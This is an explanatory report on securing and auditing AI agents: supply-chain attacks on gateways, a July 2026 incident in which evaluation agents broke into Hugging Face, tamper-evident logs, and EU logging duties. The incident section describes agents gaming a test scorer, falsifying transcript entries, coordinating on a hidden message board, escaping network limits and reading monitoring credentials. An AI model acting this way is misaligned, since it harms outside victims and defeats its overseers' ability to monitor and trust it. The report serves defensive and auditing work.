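| A second collector | Could help detect it | Could help detect it | Could reveal the extra call |

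Pinning a package means always installing a chosen version. The safest method also records a hash, a fingerprint of the exact code, because the attackers in the Trivy case moved trusted version tags to different code. PyPI recommends using lock files that contain these hashes and waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions, but this approach relies on someone else finding the malware first. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the operator makes exceptions.

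A waiting period might not have protected projects that used Trivy's old tags. The attackers copied the original dates onto their malicious code, so some of it appeared to be years old.

**Signed releases.** A signature lets users check who published a release. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and planned to publish its PyPI releases with short-lived credentials. PyPI can combine these credentials with a record of how the maintainers published a package, which could expose an upload that bypassed the usual process. The record would help less if attackers controlled that process, because the malicious release could then carry a valid signature.

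The Trivy attackers left a clue of this kind, because their forged changes had no signatures, while GitHub had signed many of the originals. GitHub's site showed "Immutable" badges beside the altered tags, so Aqua advises users to rely on full hashes instead.

Customers of an outside gateway also can't inspect the software running on its servers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running gateways in attested trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that let customers verify which software is running inside.

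Blocking outbound connections to unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen credentials to its look-alike website, but not from trying to install backdoors inside a cluster. If the Trivy malware's first upload failed and it had a suitable GitHub credential, it could instead publish the encrypted data in the victim's own GitHub account. Many software teams have to allow connections to GitHub, so they would also need to limit what each credential can do there.

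**Separate credentials.** The shop could give its gateway a monitoring key that can add traces but not read or delete them. LiteLLM's malware could still steal that key, and the thief could use it to submit false traces but not to download customers' conversations or erase evidence. Because the key is separate, the shop could also cancel it without disconnecting the agent from its model providers. For release systems, Dholakia and Jaff plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments, so a scanner can't reach the publishing credentials.

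A second, independent record can reveal tampering that doesn't show in the main one, but only if the compromised component can't change both. Installing a second monitoring library in the same application isn't enough. Langfuse, for example, attaches by default to a trace handler that the whole application shares, and it warns that this can cause conflicts with other tools built on OpenTelemetry. Malicious code inside the application could interfere with every tool that uses the handler.

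The second collector should therefore run elsewhere, under a different account. A firewall's log could show that a machine contacted the fake LiteLLM address, helping the shop judge whether attackers had stolen its keys. To detect a Log-To-Leak attack, the host could send a record of each tool call, including its destination and contents, to a store that the tool's supplier can't reach. The shop would discover the leak only after the data had gone, but it could then identify the affected customers and disconnect the supplier.

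## Agents that attacked outside systems during an evaluation

People carried out most of the attacks described so far. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to learn how the test would score them.

The fullest accounts are two reports from 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI, wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free access to its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. The scope excluded how OpenAI had handled its own alerts,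 so OpenAI is the only source for that.

### The message board and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a program through one particular flaw. An agent proves it got in by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon METR had been unable to determine.

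Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 13 July they had posted over 70,000 messages and files there. The agents also got past the network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

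### Learning about the scorer or stealing answers

METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. At first, the attack had looked like an attempt to steal answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

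*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, which let them calculate the correct flag for a task without breaking into the program.

However, the agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. A stolen answer key would not be enough to pass that check. They needed to know how the check worked to fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show them.

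As METR understands it, the check did not exist because OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. METR did not establish what the agents finally submitted, so it is unclear whether any received a false score.

METR's direct evidence about motive is fairly weak. An AI model classified the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that about 60 mainly sought information about the scorer and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' runs. Most showed some interest in both. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. The flags that agents calculated are stronger evidence, because agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them.

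The agents also ran experiments on the scorer. The scorer started only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so no agent could observe it without help. Some agents that were close to their limits left scripts behind to send a message to the board when the scorer ran, although a faulty script could have made their own task fail. One of these messages showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

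Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented the attack, since those tasks gave the agents their reason to look for a way around the test. Hiding the answers more carefully probably would not have prevented it. A shop that tests its refund agent can find and remove impossible tasks by having a person try every task first.

### Records of the attack

The attack is very well documented. The messages stayed on the package server, and OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that they cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's timeline of these actions.

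The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified an entry this way. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people, and the transcripts still showed how they had set up the false entries.

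OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents could not reach, but it does not explain the discrepancy in its report. METR cannot rule out that it missed better-hidden false entries.

A more serious threat to the monitoring came on 19 July, when agents inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to change or disable the tool.

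### Using AI to read the evidence

There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR's staff therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a problem that also affects AI judges. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The agent that summarised the episode for METR did not make clear that this was deceptive.

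Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own computers and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. METR's researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI lifted them.

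The Gaslight malware contained text that seemed designed to provoke such refusals, but in this case ordinary attack records provoked them. Hugging Face therefore advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security telemetry, was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals. It had locked the agents out by 13 July. Afterwards it changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had begun on a Saturday, so the change suggests that weekend alerts had been too slow.

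When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

By then, OpenAI had already had several warnings about its agents.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no wider response |
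| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control, rebuilt the server and limited access to it |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool reported unusual requests linked to the package server | Staff began to stop ExploitGym at 17:37 |
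| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up in files that the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Huang observes that OpenAI's evaluation monitoring detected nothing, but the company's general security tools did raise alerts. OpenAI did not routinely monitor the agents' reasoning during evaluations. It had concentrated that kind of monitoring on agents that write code for its own staff.

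The most harmful decision seems to have been on 27 June, when staff advised that the test did not need to stop, even though they knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. After the failure in July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given the agents control of the server. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents had been working together when cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

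OpenAI made the final connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence, along with an outside storage account that also appeared in OpenAI's evidence. Neither company could be sure of the full explanation until they compared records.

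### Two other detection times

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster to a problem in one of its own tests, noticing unusual outgoing data and containing the test within an hour. METR cites the institute's incident report as another example of agents using improvised message boards.

A third case took far longer to disclose. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

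| Incident | Time until the organisation running the agent knew | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Within an hour | Staff saw a signal and acted on it |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | Staff underestimated early alerts, nobody read the messages in time, and the two companies had not compared records |
| Australian files | At least 44 days | Probably a record that nobody had read |

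OpenAI had the messages and transcripts throughout the Hugging Face case, so missing records explain little of the delay. Apparently nobody was reading the messages and transcripts as they arrived. Between 16 and 20 July, the main obstacle was that nothing linked Hugging Face's evidence to the agents' owner. On 27 June the cause was different, because people read an alert and traced it to the right test but misjudged its importance.

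The institute had an easier problem because data was leaving its own test, so it could identify the source without another company's records. Its one hour is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's nine days, which include time before OpenAI had any sign of a link with Hugging Face. The time from an alert to a response is a closer comparison. OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test on 19 July, or 22 days counting from the alert on 27 June, although some evaluations paused for part of that time.

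In the Australian case, OpenAI could still give the date of the access weeks later, which suggests that a record existed. By late August the company had reviewed millions of its models' earlier runs because of the Hugging Face attack, and it may have found the access that way. OpenAI already knew in August what had happened, so the 10 to 40 days before it told the government on 10 September were a delay in reporting, not detection.

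None of these delays is evidence that an agent tampered with the monitoring. Unread transcripts and a mistaken decision are enough to explain OpenAI's nine-day delay, and the false entries METR found were too small to have hidden the attack.

### Changes to OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models, and aims to cover every case where a model has tools. Software checks for behavior such as cheating, data theft and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

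OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false. A rule like this could have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff had confirmed that the activity was real but let the test continue. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and to halt every run of a test at once.

OpenAI is also setting a common minimum level of monitoring for its research systems and adding decoys that should set off an alert if an agent touches them. Automated tests will regularly check that the controls still work, much as Datadog tested Copilot Studio's audit log with known actions. New rules will specify which behaviour staff must report to senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

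OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this attack in detail and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour, so a different attack would be a fairer test. METR's inquiry did not cover the claim.

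The monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down their plans. METR saw little interest in hiding this reasoning, even among agents that were trying to falsify their actions. It suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If later models learn to expect that their reasoning is monitored, it may become less revealing, so operators also need network and server logs that the agents cannot edit.

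Even if a company monitors its own agents better, an outside victim may still not know whose agents are attacking it. An operator can help the victim find out sooner by checking its own agents when it learns of a breach at another company. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI could also have searched its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face during the attack. The search might have missed the requests that the agents sent through other companies' services, but Hugging Face's evidence already included the name of OpenAI's server.

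## Tamper-evident logs and the legal duty to keep records

OpenAI's agents tested ways to falsify their own transcripts, and an intruder or a dishonest employee might want to falsify a company's logs. A tamper-evident log lets someone detect such changes afterwards, though it can't prevent them. Most designs use a hash chain.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the fingerprint before it:

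h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's log has four entries, and an insider changes the refund in entry 2 from £400 to £40. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent looks up the order | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2. Agent refunds £400 (changed to £40) | a94b | 07d2 |
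| 3. Agent replies to the customer | 3f60 | e8b5 |
| 4. Agent closes the case | d217 | 41ac |

An auditor recalculates the fingerprints from the beginning. At entry 2 she gets 07d2, but the log contains a94b, so she knows something has changed. If the insider had replaced that fingerprint too, she would find a mismatch at entry 3. To remove every mismatch, he would have to recalculate all the fingerprints from entry 2 to the end.

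He can do this easily if he controls the whole log, because the calculation uses no secret. The rebuilt log would pass every internal check. The auditor could expose it only if she had an earlier fingerprint that he couldn't alter, such as a copy of d217.

Deleting entry 4 takes even less work. The first three entries still form a valid chain, so the auditor can detect the deletion only if they know from another source that the log once ended in d217.

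Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested tamper detection on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and a simple hash chain exposed the changes at all but the last entry. It also never detected a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each version is a valid chain, so an auditor has to compare them with a fingerprint published earlier.

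### Where to keep the fingerprints

The shop could send its latest fingerprint to its accountants every hour, or save it in storage that nobody can overwrite. Each copy protects only the entries made before it. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a day at a steady rate, an intruder could rewrite the records of up to about 83 recent payments without contradicting the last hourly copy.

Signing the entries also makes forgery harder, unless the intruder finds the signing key on the same machine. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing records of agent sessions, credits Schneier and Kelsey with a 1999 method that protects entries made before a break-in. Their method changes the key as the log grows, so an intruder can't use the current key to forge older entries.

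Bindschaedler and colleagues published their fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They estimated that publishing one fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They acknowledge a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for internal audits. A blockchain is more useful when two companies in a dispute never agreed on a neutral record keeper, so the shop probably doesn't need one.

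### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check a hash chain, an auditor normally needs every entry. A Merkle tree lets the shop prove that one entry is in the log without revealing the others. It combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. For the four-entry log:

- A = H(H(entry 1), H(entry 2))
- B = H(H(entry 3), H(entry 4))
- root = H(A, B)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the shop reveals entry 2, the fingerprint of entry 1, and B. The auditor calculates A and then the root, and compares it with the root the shop published earlier. She doesn't see entries 1, 3 or 4. To stop her guessing short entries from their fingerprints, the software should add a random value to each entry before hashing it.

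The proof stays small because doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to it. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, a common hash function. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only a 3 KB proof.

Hashing can also work alongside data deletion. If the chain covered customers' messages directly, deleting an old conversation would make part of the chain impossible to check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, computes its chain from fingerprints of the content and stores the content separately in encrypted form. The operator can erase old content and still verify that the agent's actions and the decisions about them are in the log.

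### Why a valid log can still be false or incomplete

A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, whether or not it is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to the harness's records, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

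They also found gaps they had not created. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. In one case, the model requested three tool calls at once. SWE-agent accepts only one at a time, so it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed these gaps or Copilot's missing file names.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that nobody can confirm a log is complete from the log alone. Suppose a log lists two approved refunds. The agent may have paid only those two, or it may also have paid a third without approval and left it out. The log is the same in both cases, so no test that reads only the log can tell them apart, even if the log is signed.

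### Matching 100 calls against 97

An operator can look for missing entries through reconciliation, matching the agent's log against the log of the service it called. The code that makes each call should create an identifier and send it to the service, so that it appears in both logs. Without a shared identifier, the operator would have to match calls by time and amount, and could confuse two £40 refunds made in the same minute.

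Suppose the agent's log lists 100 calls to the payment provider on Monday, and the provider's log lists 97. The difference of three could mean very different things.

| Calls found | If every provider entry matches | If two provider entries have no match |
|---|---:|---:|
| In both logs | 97 | 95 |
| Only in the agent's log | 3 | 5 |
| Only in the provider's log | 0 | 2 |

If all 97 of the provider's entries match, three calls are missing from its log. The agent may have invented them, but they may also have failed before they reached the provider, or the provider may not log requests it rejects. The provider may also have dated calls made around midnight to Tuesday, or lost the entries. The shop can check its bank account to see whether the three refunds went out.

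Two calls that appear only in the provider's log are more worrying, because the shop may have paid refunds that its own log doesn't show. But the agent may not be responsible, since an employee or a thief could have used its account.

Zhao invents a similar case for teaching, in which a company says that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The mail server shows four such emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent might have sent the fourth by another route, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the account. Zhao therefore draws no conclusion until another record shows who sent it.

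If the approval log is complete, a single email that the agent definitely sent without approval disproves the company's claim. Proving the claim is harder, because the company has to match every email to an approval and show that no email could have bypassed the mail server.

Even if the totals match, a compromised gateway could have changed an amount, so the shop should compare the amounts as well as the identifiers. The agent could also have called a different service, whose log the shop never checked.

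As with a second collector, the two logs must come from separate systems. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) detected a deleted call in all 48 test runs by comparing the log with a second record. However, the same process produced both records, so they weren't independent.

### Tests of a second record

Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation by keeping a second record outside the harness. It contained every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Their software then looked for anything that appeared in one record but not the other.

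The rules for one test were fixed before the records were created. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it did find calls that SWE-agent had genuinely dropped. In a separate test, AI models and people who saw only the harness's record did much worse. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Human reviewers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

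The comparison needs exceptions for text that the harnesses normally write or leave out. Before the researchers added these, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in an earlier set. They tested only five harnesses, on tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer tasks might cause other problems.

In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of messages also contained the false pass. The record of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it showed that the test program had ended with an error.

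An operator that controlled both records could still alter the second. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched. A company whose model provider keeps such copies could ask for them in a dispute.

### Receipts from the service

An agent's owner may not have access to the logs of the services the agent calls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The agent and its operator don't have the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

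Figuera also describes earlier designs that began in 2025. In Agent Receipts, the agent's own platform signs the record. Signet later let tool servers sign their responses too. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) has the software that runs the agent sign a receipt for each tool call. This can catch a model that reports a call it never made, but not an operator that falsifies the receipts.

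Receipts from the service are stronger evidence, but Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue them. A service could also help the operator lie, and actions that involve no participating service leave no receipt. The shop could get the same kind of evidence more easily from its payment provider's existing transaction records.

### Auditing long-running agents, and the cost

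An agent that works for hours can go wrong between tool calls. Suppose the shop tells its agent never to refund more than £100 without approval. As the conversation grows, the harness replaces the older part with a summary that omits the limit, and the agent then refunds £400 without asking. A log of tool calls would show the refund but not the summary that left out the limit.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add a hash-chained record whenever the harness moves information between the model's prompt, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world. The records cover eight kinds of transfer, including summarising a conversation, saving a memory, undoing work and passing a task to another agent. In the refund example, the record would show that the limit disappeared during summarisation.

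They tested the design on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault.

| Record and checks | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spans in OpenTelemetry's format for AI | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records with fixed and AI checks | 98.3% | 0% |

Fixed checks missed only rules that a summary had lost through rewording, and most of the remaining improvement came from a language model comparing the meaning. But Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records were designed to reveal, so the results probably overstate how well the design would work on unfamiliar faults. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator doesn't rewrite the stored records.

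These records cost little to write, at least in tests.

| Design | Typical time per record | Size per record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | About 48 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| Shah and Kathrotia | 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, or 81.6 for a summary | 524 bytes on average |

Plain logging took about 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 272 bytes in the Flight Recorder test, so the protection added less than the table suggests. If each of the shop's 100,000 daily tasks made five tool calls, the Flight Recorder would use about 24 seconds of computing time and 256 MB of storage a day. Running checks with a language model or storing full conversations and screenshots would use much more computing time or storage.

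### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that assesses people's credit for a bank would probably count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

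The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate, robust and resistant to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance |
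| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the retention period. Six months would be too short for some investigations, such as one into the AgentSmith flaw.

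The EU postponed these duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also notes a grace period for some existing systems.

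The Act doesn't explicitly require tamper-evident logs. Article 12 requires logs to help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. A log that an insider can secretly rewrite is poor evidence for any of these purposes, but the text doesn't specify how to protect logs. Article 15 might cover an outsider who plants text in a log to change a high-risk agent's decisions. Whether it covers an authorised employee who edits the log afterwards is less clear, because its wording concerns unauthorised third parties.

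Even an unaltered log may not be enough to show the human oversight that Article 14 requires. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the recording duty and still lack the information needed to judge whether oversight was effective. If the bank's log shows only that an employee clicked "approve", an investigator can't tell what she saw or whether she could have stopped the agent.

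### What technical standards may add

Technical standards could make the logging duty more specific. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to Zhao, the European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September 2026. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft.

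*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links record-keeping to ISO/IEC 24970 and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't show that any particular log is complete.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, says that agents' audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". This is a condition for following the draft, not a legal duty. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A tamper-evident log with every listed field could therefore show that an agent issued a refund without showing the amount.
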